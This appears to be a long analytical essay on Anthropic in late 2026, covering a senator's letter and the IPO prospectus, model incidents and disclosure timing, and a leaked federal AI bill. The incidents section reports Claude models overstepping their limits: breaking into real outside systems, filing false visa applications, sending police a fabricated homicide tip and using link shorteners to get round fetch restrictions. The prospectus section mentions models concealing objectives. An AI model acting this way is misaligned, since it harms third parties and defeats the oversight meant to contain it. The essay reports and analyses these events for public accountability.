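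Amodei has also sounded much calmer than Moreno's selection suggests. In September the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Amodei answered that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". So8res is Nate Soares, a prominent pessimist about AI and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and he considers that answer an evasion. So within two months Amodei drew attacks from Moreno for spreading panic and from Soares for avoiding the question. Still, it was Amodei himself, not his staff, who said that he mostly agreed with Coxon.

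Moreno's main argument was about the IPO. He asked how Amodei could invite Americans to put their "hard-earned savings" into Anthropic's "continued development" while warning them that the product "could ultimately lead to their extinction". He wrote that trading could start that month and that investors were discussing a valuation close to $2 trillion, about 42 times the company's revenue. Those figures imply annual revenue of roughly $48 billion. Investors would pay that multiple only if they expected enormous growth, so they were betting that AI would become very powerful, which the people issuing the warnings also believe.

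In the letter, Moreno called Amodei's approach "alarmist". His press office used a harsher word when it titled the press release "Moreno Blasts Anthropic CEO for Hypocritical Approach to Super Intelligence". Targeted News Service carried the release.

Moreno wanted Amodei to put more emphasis on how AI can improve Americans' lives, strengthen national security and defend against attacks that also use AI, according to 李's article *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策* ("Republicans attack talk of AI danger, Democrats question Big Tech's influence on Trump's AI policy") on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. With China in mind, Moreno added that dealing with the risks of frontier AI does not mean pausing development or giving up America's technological lead. These requests concern what Amodei says in public and would not change what Anthropic builds.

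### False warnings and harmful ones

People may object to a warning because they think it is false, or because they think it does harm even if it is true. Several Republicans had already made the first objection in September. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that some Republicans on Capitol Hill trusted the technology, distrusted the biggest companies and dismissed the apocalyptic talk as a money grab. David Sacks's theory of a political ploy is another objection of this kind.

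Moreno took the second position. In the passages that Stan and 李 report, he did not dispute Hubinger's 10 percent or Amodei's 25 percent, and he offered no estimate of his own. He objected to the numbers' effect on the public. He also complained that the "panic-inducing commentary" leaves out how AI can defend Americans against the threats it describes, which makes little sense unless some of those threats are real. The word "alarmist" hints at exaggeration, and "hypocritical" hints that Amodei may not believe his own warnings, but Moreno did not argue for either.

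The two complaints need different answers. Anthropic could show its evidence about how models behave to someone who thinks the warnings are false, but it would need to persuade Moreno that people are better off hearing them. The law already requires companies to disclose risks to people who are about to buy their shares.

### What the law requires of a company selling shares

A company that offers shares to the American public has to register the offering with the SEC, usually on Form S-1. The main part of the form is the prospectus, the document meant for investors. SEC rules require it to discuss the material factors that make the investment risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For events that may never happen, courts consider both how likely the event is and how large it would be, so even a small chance of an enormous disaster can be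 material. If a prospectus misstates or omits a material fact, buyers can sue the company, its directors, the officers who signed the form and the banks that underwrote the sale.

Anthropic therefore had to warn "those same Americans", as Moreno called them, if its leaders believed the risk was material. Selling shares while issuing grim warnings is also less strange than Moreno made it sound. Tobacco companies have done both for decades, with a health warning on every pack, though smokers, unlike people exposed to risks from AI, choose to take the risk.

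Securities law also complicates Moreno's requests. A company preparing an IPO cannot freely promote its shares outside the prospectus, and lawyers usually tell executives to keep quiet in the weeks beforehand. A burst of good news from Amodei in October might therefore have concerned the SEC, even if it pleased Moreno.

Business journalists had anticipated the problem. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), published two days after Coxon resigned, called the end of civilization "a doozy of a risk factor" and raised the question of how Anthropic's lawyers at Wilson Sonsini would word it. The website The State of AI argued that existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss for five years, because it helped set the company apart from its rivals. Officers and directors would sign an SEC filing that contained the same beliefs.

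### The risks in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic made the prospectus public on 26 October, three weeks after the letter. By Nolan's count, about 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risk. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. The section also covers competition, the economy and the other usual subjects, so its length is a poor measure of candor.

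The unusual part is about the product. Anthropic writes that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people "within our organization" share this concern. It describes several ways things could go wrong:

- Highly autonomous models might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", because they are misaligned or are trying to preserve themselves.
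- Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including research on safety. A misaligned model could undermine that work or plant flaws in the training of later models.
- Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how aligned they are.
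- People could misuse the models for cyberattacks, and misuse in biology could do even more harm.

Anthropic adds that the whole insurance industry together might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Mills called these some of the most extreme risk factors in the history of IPOs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the same document was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. In his view, the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible. The two verdicts are compatible because Mills was comparing the filing with those of other companies going public, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with what Anthropic's own staff say. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic had moved some way toward the tone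 Moreno wanted, even though understating a risk in an S-1 can get a company sued.

Anthropic also warned investors that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action," according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Moreno's letter is a mild example of what the company warned about. Two days before he wrote, *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported some of this and noted that companies routinely warn about changes in policy.

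Anthropic had reason to take the warning seriously. In February Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon then designated the company a "supply-chain risk". A federal district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its First Amendment rights. But the company lost the next round in September, when a split panel of appeals judges upheld the Pentagon's label. Anthropic then requested a rehearing before the full court. Nolan reports that the company expects the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ends. Nolan also lists nationalization among the political risks. In *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*, Engadget's Bonifacic (2026) thought the company was right to be worried.

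### Whether the sale and the warning conflict

Moreno's argument is weak as financial advice. Human extinction would wipe out every other investment along with Anthropic's shares, so the risk gives investors no reason to prefer a bond or a rival's stock. Smaller disasters matter more to shareholders. After an AI-assisted attack that killed thousands of people, Anthropic would still exist and would face claims that no insurer could pay.

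Moreno's argument is much stronger as a moral one. He wrote that savers would be funding Anthropic's continued development, and the prospectus strengthens his point. Mowshowitz says the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", another name for recursive self-improvement, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Anyone who buys the shares helps to pay for work that also endangers people who don't buy them.

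Anthropic can argue that the race would go on without it. But PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) pointed out that the IPO filing came only weeks after Amodei's essay in favor of slowing down, and by Mowshowitz's reading the company has told investors that it will not slow down alone. It would accept outside evaluators working inside the company and leave the rest until the whole industry agrees. Impatient shareholders probably won't stop it from slowing down, since the founders keep most of the control through a special class of share, but its spending might. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand.

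Moreno's requests do not follow from his own argument. If a product has a real chance of killing its investors, the natural conclusion is that the company should not sell the shares or should not build the product. He asked for neither. If Hubinger's 10 percent figure is about right, a more cheerful Amodei would leave savers worse informed about what they were buying. If the figure is far too high, Anthropic ought to correct it, and talking about national security instead would not do that.

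Gentler language makes sense if the danger is real but manageable and fear of it is itself harmful. Moreno's remark about the American lead suggests that he holds this view and shares Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's worry about pausing while China does not.

### The replies

Amodei publicly defended Anthropic's record on 21 October. Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that Amodei cited the company's costly decisions to hold back its Mythos model for four months and to turn away companies controlled by the People's Republic of China. He presented them as part of a "race to the top", the company's long-standing idea that a careful frontier lab pushes its rivals to be careful too.

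Keeping a finished product off the market for four months is a decent answer to the charge of hypocrisy, since a company that saw the danger only as marketing would be unlikely to do it. Turning away Chinese-controlled customers is also relevant to Moreno's concern about the American lead. But a saver can't judge from either decision whether the remaining risk is acceptable. And five days later Anthropic published a prospectus that Mowshowitz thought played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

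Other members of Congress soon raised opposing concerns about the IPO. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Amodei on 27 October, the day after the prospectus came out. Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave 'Americans Holding* (2026) reported that she feared ordinary Americans would be left "holding the bag".

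*Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注* ("Anthropic questioned twice in one day as IPO filing draws lawmakers' attention"), an article by 杨 on the Chinese technology site DoNews, summarized Warren's questions. She asked whether Anthropic's safety controls were keeping up with its models and how the money from the IPO would affect the risks. She also asked the company to explain the spending commitments it cannot cancel and how much of its revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing ties to it. She set a deadline of 3 November, election day.

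Moreno and Warren were both worried about the same small investors, but Moreno wanted Amodei to tell them less about catastrophe, while Warren wanted him to tell them more. 李 saw a similar split between the parties in the week of Moreno's letter, when Warren and Senator Richard Blumenthal were asking the administration about the industry's influence on AI policy. As of 29 October, 杨 had seen no public sign that Warren's questions had delayed the offering.

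## Anthropic's late disclosure of incidents on government websites

On Thursday 8 October 2026, three days after Moreno asked Amodei to stop alarming the public, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had filed 20 applications for American visas. An administration official told Curi that Anthropic had been "hiding the ball", because Amodei had attended a gathering with Trump in late September without mentioning the incidents.

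Anthropic seems to have waited one to two and a half weeks before telling the government. Whether it was hiding anything depends largely on the day it discovered the incidents, which the government's statement gives only as "late September".

### The more serious incidents of the summer

Both companies had been disclosing incidents of this kind since July. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of outside organizations. It published these findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

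Claude's instructions in these tests described a simulation with no internet connection. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests, there was a connection, and Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude used basic hacking techniques. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that would have blocked these techniques so that it could measure what the model could do.

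Anthropic's search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case, from January. The company added this case on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). By then it had widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and a first pass had selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The wider search found "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

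Another incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. In nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. This time the testers had deliberately left the internet connection on. The institute reported the incident on 4 August, and Anthropic's analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), followed in October.

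At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two faults in the company's models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had also temporarily paused some training and some cybersecurity tests.

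### Visa applications and a false murder tip

The October incidents were milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), dated Friday 9 October, covers both tests and the company's everyday use of Claude, and sorts the incidents into four groups:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
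- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token (a kind of password for software).
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on the tool with which it fetches web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic did not name any of the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

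The public therefore learned about the visa applications from a State Department official, who described them in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The model had sent one application in May and 19 in August, all through the form on the department's public website. The department processed none of them, and the official said that none of its systems had been hacked. The word "breaches" in Axios's headline is too strong for this, since anyone can fill in a public form. It fits the first of Anthropic's four groups better, because running commands on someone else's server is a break-in by most definitions, but the summary at the top of the company's report does not link that group to any government agency.

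The most disturbing case was a false tip to police. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 contacted a local police department about a homicide, writing "I may have information regarding this case" and describing "seeing someone matching the description in the area". Claude left the name and contact fields empty. Philadelphia police confirmed that they had received a false homicide tip from an Anthropic model.

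Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than those of July and September "from an alignment and security perspective". The judgment about impact seems right for the visas. It is harder to accept for the tip, because an invented witness can waste detectives' time or direct them toward an innocent person, and detectives cannot call an anonymous tipster back to check. If the tip did no damage, that was partly luck. Anthropic's comparison also concerns what the behavior reveals about the model and the company's security, not how much harm a stranger might have suffered.

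The company then restricted some kinds of internet access during testing. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that it had cut live web access for internal evaluations. This remedy is blunt but probably effective for tests, since a model cannot submit a real form it cannot reach. It does less to address the cases that arose in internal use. It also makes the tests less realistic, because customers will let Claude use the live web.

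Nineteen of the 20 visa applications date from August, the month after Anthropic's first disclosure. Anthropic says it spent that month improving how it contained and monitored its models. The improvements either came too late to stop the applications or did not cover the tests that produced them.

### What Anthropic knew in September

Amodei saw Trump twice in the last days of September. *Let's go and let's win* (Constantin, 2026) dates their private dinner to Sunday 27 September. Curi's official complained about the second meeting, the White House summit on 29 September.

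If Anthropic found the visa applications on 22 September, for example, Amodei had two good opportunities to tell the president, but if it found them on 30 September, he had nothing to tell. It is also possible that Anthropic's reviewers knew and Amodei did not, although after the events of that summer, news of an incident involving a federal agency would probably have reached him quickly.

It is also slightly unclear when Anthropic told the White House. Anthropic contacted the State Department on Thursday 8 October, and Curi gives the same day for "U.S. officials" in general. The White House's Super Intelligence Force said in a statement that Anthropic had contacted it "earlier today", and Axios published the statement on Friday evening. The Force may have heard a day after the State Department, or it may have written its statement on Thursday.

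Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the agencies once it finished its reviews. This is a reasonable explanation for not publishing sooner, because a company that reports every suspicious transcript will report many false alarms, and some of the organizations needed time to fix weaknesses. It is a weaker reason for not telling the State Department, which could have searched its own records for the applications while Anthropic was still reading transcripts. Reporting deadlines in other fields usually run from discovery. European data protection law, for instance, gives a company 72 hours to report a breach of personal data after becoming aware of it, and lets the company send any missing details later.

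Still, the October disclosure was not slow by Anthropic's own standards. The company found the transcripts containing the fourth hacking case in August and published the case on 9 September, up to five and a half weeks later. Its regular risk reports come out every three to six months, so on that schedule the visa applications might have stayed private until the winter.

The official's suspicion also had precedent in Congress, where some people already thought Anthropic was being vague about what it had known and when. In a letter of 10 August, members of the House had asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, an outside testing firm, noticed strange activity in the test environments before 23 July. They asked again in a follow-up letter, which Rep. Casar's office published, because Anthropic's response "did not address" the question. In the follow-up, they also compared Anthropic unfavorably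 with OpenAI, which had quarantined the model at the center of its own incident and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards.

The best evidence for the official's charge may be the September statement that there were "no other cases of similar or worse severity." The search of 481 million transcripts covered many tests unrelated to hacking, and could well have included those in which Claude applied for visas. If so, the search may have picked up the applications and ranked them as minor. The statement would then be true, but an official who read it in September and heard about 20 false visa applications in October could understandably feel misled. The Force's own statement does not go that far, since it accepts late September as the time of discovery.

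Anthropic reported the incidents itself, which counts against the charge that it was "hiding the ball." The State Department had processed none of the applications, and by its official's account the news came from the company. A firm determined to hide the incidents could probably have said nothing. But the coming IPO also gave Anthropic a selfish reason to come forward. It was about to publish its prospectus, and investors who learned of the incidents only after buying shares might have sued. On this evidence, "slow" is a fair description, but "hiding the ball" is a claim about Anthropic's intentions, and the official did not share any knowledge of those with Axios.

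### The government's order to report incidents

The Super Intelligence Force was only days old when Anthropic called. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group. Its other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon.

In their statement of 9 October, the leaders told Anthropic to be fully open, at once, with the affected organizations and the public, and to provide "remediation services" to them and to "any harmed Americans". In a separate section, they said all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair the damage, cooperate with law enforcement and put safeguards in place. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they wrote. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described this as a rare effort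 by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

The statement reads as if the companies already had "obligations", and mentions the memorandum of understanding they signed with Trump in September. Trump has called that memorandum "morally binding", which is much weaker than legally binding. Curi and colleagues described the federal approach before October as "voluntary at least in name".

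State law was stricter on paper. Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. The definition mostly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks and models that deceive their own developers, so it probably excludes the visa applications and the false tip. If the deadline had applied, Anthropic would have met it if it discovered the incidents on 23 September or later, and missed it by a day or two if it discovered them earlier that week.

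The new federal order is weaker than it sounds, because it cites no law and names no penalty, and a White House task force cannot ordinarily create a legal duty for private companies by issuing a statement. According to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October but did not discuss any new laws or rules. But the administration has other ways to hurt a company that ignores it, as Anthropic knew from its fight with the Pentagon.

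Michael is to build the reporting system, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Under its charter, the Force has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The Force also asked the president's council of science advisers, which Sacks chairs, for a report on AI risk that covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability".

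The industry complained to Axios that the reporting process is unclear, and it has a point. The government had no reporting process in late September, and the order of 9 October does not define an incident. Read literally, the order would cover every time a model uses a link shortener to get around a limit. The first pass of Anthropic's search flagged 9.2 million transcripts that might show internet access. Almost all of them were presumably harmless, but the number gives an idea of how many borderline cases a vague rule could produce. Companies would need to know how serious an incident has to be, how soon they must report it and to whom.

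The complaint does not help Anthropic much in this case, though, because the company did not need a formal process to recognize that the State Department would want to know about false visa applications.

### Friday nights and weekends

More broadly, Curi claimed that Friday night news and weekend blog posts had become the two companies' "bread and butter". The report of 9 October is the obvious example, although its release time is hard to establish. The page's metadata lists the publication time as 16:09 UTC, or 12:09 p.m. in Washington. But Curi called it a "Friday evening blog post", and Axios's story from that day describes the timing as "late Friday". Axios created that story at 6:47 p.m. Washington time and republished it with more details at 7:34 p.m.

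The report more likely came out in the evening. Anthropic seems to enter these times by hand, since its page of 23 October gives exactly midnight. If somebody in San Francisco typed the local time, 4:09 p.m., without converting it, the report came out at 7:09 p.m. in Washington, between Axios's two timestamps. This is a guess, but it would reconcile all the times. It would also mean that Anthropic published the report during its normal working hours on Friday.

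The table lists nine major statements about safety that the two companies or their leaders published between July and October.

| Date | Company | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 21 July | OpenAI | First disclosure that its models had escaped a test environment |
| Thursday 30 July | Anthropic | Three hacking incidents |
| Wednesday 26 August | OpenAI | Full technical report on its incident |
| Monday 31 August | Anthropic | Changes to security and alignment work |
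| Sunday 6 September | OpenAI | Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* |
| Wednesday 9 September | Anthropic | Fourth hacking incident and wider search |
| Weekend of 12–13 September | Anthropic | Amodei's essay asking the industry to slow down |
| Friday 9 October | Anthropic | Visa applications, false tip and similar cases |
| Friday 23 October | Anthropic | Analysis of the UK incident |

Four of the nine releases came out between Friday and Sunday, close to the three in seven expected by chance. Most companies publish very little at weekends, so their share would normally be lower, but nine releases are too few to prove a habit. There may have been another release around Saturday 26 September, the date of an Axios story about security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that Curi and colleagues linked to.

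The worst news does not fit the pattern, because both companies disclosed their models' break-ins between Tuesday and Thursday, when reporters and congressional staff were at work. The two weekend essays were meant to attract attention, and Amodei in particular can hardly have hoped that a call to slow down the whole industry would go unnoticed.

The two Friday releases have innocent explanations too. The Force had told Anthropic to be open with the public immediately, so waiting until Monday 12 October would have defied the government. But Anthropic chose to make its calls on a Thursday, and it must have had much of the report ready by then. Anthropic last changed the page for the 23 October release at 10:51 that morning, Washington time. The UK institute published its own independent report alongside it, so Anthropic probably did not pick the date alone. That release came the day before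 Curi's article, which may be why Friday releases were on people's minds.

Congressional offices complain that weekend announcements leave everyone angry on Monday. This is more plausible than the idea that Anthropic times announcements to bury bad news, since staff who spend a Sunday reading about catastrophic risks will resent it whatever the company intended.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

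Curi mentioned the FTC's developing investigation of the two companies in half a sentence, and did not say what the agency suspected, which law it was relying on or whether it had sent the companies any formal demands. The FTC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so news that an inquiry exists often leaks long before the public learns what it is about.

The agency's main power comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive practices. Either prohibition could apply to OpenAI and Anthropic. A company deceives consumers if it advertises safety precautions it does not take, and the summer's incidents raise the question of whether either company did so. The ban on unfair competition would be relevant to Amodei's suggestion that the biggest companies coordinate how fast they develop AI. These possibilities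 follow from the law, and Curi's article does not favor one over the other.

Ferguson's two jobs make the inquiry more important than its half-sentence mention suggests. As a leader of the Super Intelligence Force, he put his name to a warning that the government would not tolerate "delayed notification", but the Force announced no penalty for such delays. As chairman of the FTC, he leads an agency that can sue companies and compel them to hand over documents. If the inquiry covers safety incidents, Anthropic may have to show investigators when it found the visa applications.

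## Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal AI law

On Friday 16 October 2026, a week after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had written for Congress. It was a discussion draft, which lawmakers comment on before anyone introduces it, and Anthropic had been quietly showing it to a few congressional offices. AI safety advocates, who usually side with Anthropic, were the angriest readers. They thought the bill would make it even harder to stop a dangerous model. Within days the company promised to rewrite part of the bill, and in December Amodei said he had not read it.

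### From evaluation to court order

Some of the draft resembles rules that a few states already have. Frontier labs would have to put their safety rules in writing, report publicly on each new model, protect whistleblowers and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes these provisions and a procedure for blocking a model.

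The procedure starts with independent evaluators, who register with Commerce and periodically assess a lab and its models. The lab may pay them if the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". Evaluators who find an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill must tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing their assessment, so an evaluator who spotted the danger in the first week of a two-month assessment could apparently wait until the end. With the visa applications, Anthropic had likewise told the government only after finishing its reviews.

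To block the model, Commerce would have to ask the federal district court in Washington, D.C., for an order. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that Commerce would need to make its own detailed case, separate from anything the evaluator had reported, and that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to either of them. American courts usually give some weight to an agency's technical findings, but under this clause a judge with no scientific training would have to decide afresh whether a model can help someone build a pathogen. The judge would also have to consider how much the order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

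No other federal "department, agency, or officer" could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use.

The draft would also preempt state laws on public disclosure of AI risks, outside evaluation of models and reporting of critical incidents. It would leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said states could also keep their whistleblower laws and their common law on liability, which lets injured people sue.

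### The threshold and the "50 deaths" shorthand

A court could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from one of three causes:

- the creation or release of a biological weapon
- the model evading its developer's controls
- a cyberattack

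Many people shortened this to "50 deaths", as Curi did in Axios. Neely (2026) wrote "50 or more deaths" in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, and a TechCrunch headline referred to 50 or more people who "could be killed". The shorthand makes the threshold look much higher than it is, because disasters usually injure more people than they kill. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and severely injured about 50, so about 63 victims would count toward the draft's threshold. The attack still wouldn't qualify, because sarin is a chemical weapon and Politico's list of causes includes only biological ones.

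TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) also mocked the threshold, joking that killing 49 people and causing $999 million in damage apparently isn't a problem. Neely was fairer, pointing out that a threshold for blocking a release "is not a declaration that smaller harms are acceptable". The families of 49 victims could still sue, but a lawsuit would compensate them only after the harm that blocking a model is meant to prevent.

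Two invented cases illustrate the test. In the first, an evaluator finishes testing an unreleased model on a Monday and concludes that it can guide someone with no laboratory training through making a contagious pathogen. The safeguards are easy to get around, the lab plans to release the model in ten days, and the evaluator expects an outbreak to make at least 500 people seriously ill. A biological weapon is on the list of causes, 500 is above the threshold of 50, and the release date makes the risk imminent on most readings. The evaluator has until Thursday to tell Commerce. If the evaluator waits until then, Commerce has one week before the release to gather its own evidence and persuade a judge.

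In the second case, criminals are already using a released model to break into hospital computers. Commerce expects 8 deaths, 30 serious injuries and $600 million in damage if the model stays available. The cause is on the bill's list and the danger is present, but the expected harm falls short of both thresholds, 51 victims and $1 billion, and the bill offers no way to combine the two. Commerce therefore has no grounds to suspend the model, and no other federal agency may do so. On Hashim's reading, a state would need a ground other than catastrophic risk.

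Real incidents have so far been closer to the second case than the first. Politico noted that none of the hacks and intrusions the labs disclosed in the summer seems to have caused widespread deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Because the legal test concerns what a model could do, Commerce could argue that a model that escaped its test environment once might do far worse next time, but it would then have to show that this worse event was imminent.

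The word "imminent" probably matters more than either number. Hubinger fears extinction within a decade, which would be far worse than a hospital hack, but a judge would struggle to call a disaster imminent if it might be eight years away. The draft therefore suits emergencies better than the slow loss of control that Anthropic's own researchers warn about. Neely expected the law's effectiveness to depend on the definition of "imminent" and the burden of proof, which seems right.

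### The same numbers in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act

Cimino defended the threshold by saying that Anthropic had taken it directly from California law. The numbers do match those in SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

California's SB 53, by contrast, uses the definition to set which dangers large developers must address in their published safety frameworks and to help determine which incidents they must report. The law does not give the state power to block a model. When Anthropic endorsed it, the company emphasized that developers would be publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks and would face fines for breaking them.

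If the threshold is too high, a disclosure law leaves the public with too little information, and a blocking law lets people keep using a dangerous model. SB 53 limits the disclosure problem with extra triggers, so a developer must report a loss of control that injures even one person.

It makes sense to set a higher threshold of danger for banning a model than for requiring a report, because a report costs a company little and a ban can cost it billions. Fifty-one victims is a defensible threshold for taking a product off the market, but a law that sets it is harder to defend when it also rules out most other ways of stopping a model.

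As introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the bipartisan *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also uses the same numbers and copies much of California's definition. It calls a catastrophic risk "imminent" when it is present or impending. Politico reported that the act would let the government stop the deployment of risky models. That power therefore probably depends on the same figure of 50 people. If so, the threshold is not a reason to prefer the FRONTIER Act to Anthropic's draft.

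| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July version | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same | The same |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | The same, and cyber weapons | Biological |
| Other causes | Cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without human oversight; loss of control | The same | Cyberattacks; loss of control |
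| Main use of the threshold | Planning, disclosure and reporting | Planning, reporting, evaluation and probably blocking | Blocking |
| Outside evaluators | Not required | Need a license from Commerce | Register with Commerce and certify themselves |

The larger difference between the two federal bills is how they treat evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license evaluators only after finding that they are independent of the AI industry and that their methods are adequate. An evaluator would lose its license if a model it had approved later turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

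The standard that evaluators apply under the FRONTIER Act is looser than these procedures suggest. A developer meets it if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. An evaluator who thought a model might cure several cancers could approve it despite a real chance of disaster. The assessments apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, and very few companies meet those thresholds.

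### The objections

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators without licenses would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price". The ban on payments that depend on the result would not prevent this, because evaluators would know that a lab could pay a strict evaluator in full and then hire a more lenient one the next year. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that wanted high ratings chose and paid the agencies that issued them. Licensing would at least give evaluators a reason to be strict, since they could lose their licenses.

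Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the draft made him "viscerally angry". He complained, among other things, that it requires the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but does not mention the harm from leaving it available. This flaw is real but perhaps smaller than it sounds. Before a judge weighed the two harms, Commerce would already have proved an imminent risk to more than 50 people, and any sensible judge would take that into account. The requirement that Commerce prove everything without deference is likely to protect far more models than this omission.

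Calvin's more serious claim was that the draft "likely makes it harder than under existing law" for a court to restrict a frontier model. Today a state attorney general might ask a state court to stop a dangerous product under public nuisance or consumer protection law. Nobody knows whether that would work against a frontier model. According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, but the FRONTIER Act would not. The draft would replace the fifty states' untested power with a single federal power that is narrow and slow.

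Both bills would preempt SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, the main state laws on frontier AI. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, was among the critics Hashim cited. He had already accused OpenAI of trying to stop states from regulating AI.

Bullock had objected to preemption before, in a proposal by two members of Congress, Obernolte and Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on their discussion draft, which led to the FRONTIER Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called their proposal the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

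Hashim also found Anthropic's draft "remarkably rigid". Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and since the states could not act either, only Congress could strengthen the rules. That would be strange for a company whose co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that AI might achieve full recursive self-improvement in 2027. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued that a law that overrides many state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can change over time.

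The FRONTIER Act does better here, though not in every respect. Commerce would review the act's requirements for safety frameworks every year, but it could only raise the thresholds of computing power and company size above which the act applies. If cheaper methods allowed a smaller company to build a dangerous model, Commerce could not lower the thresholds to cover that company.

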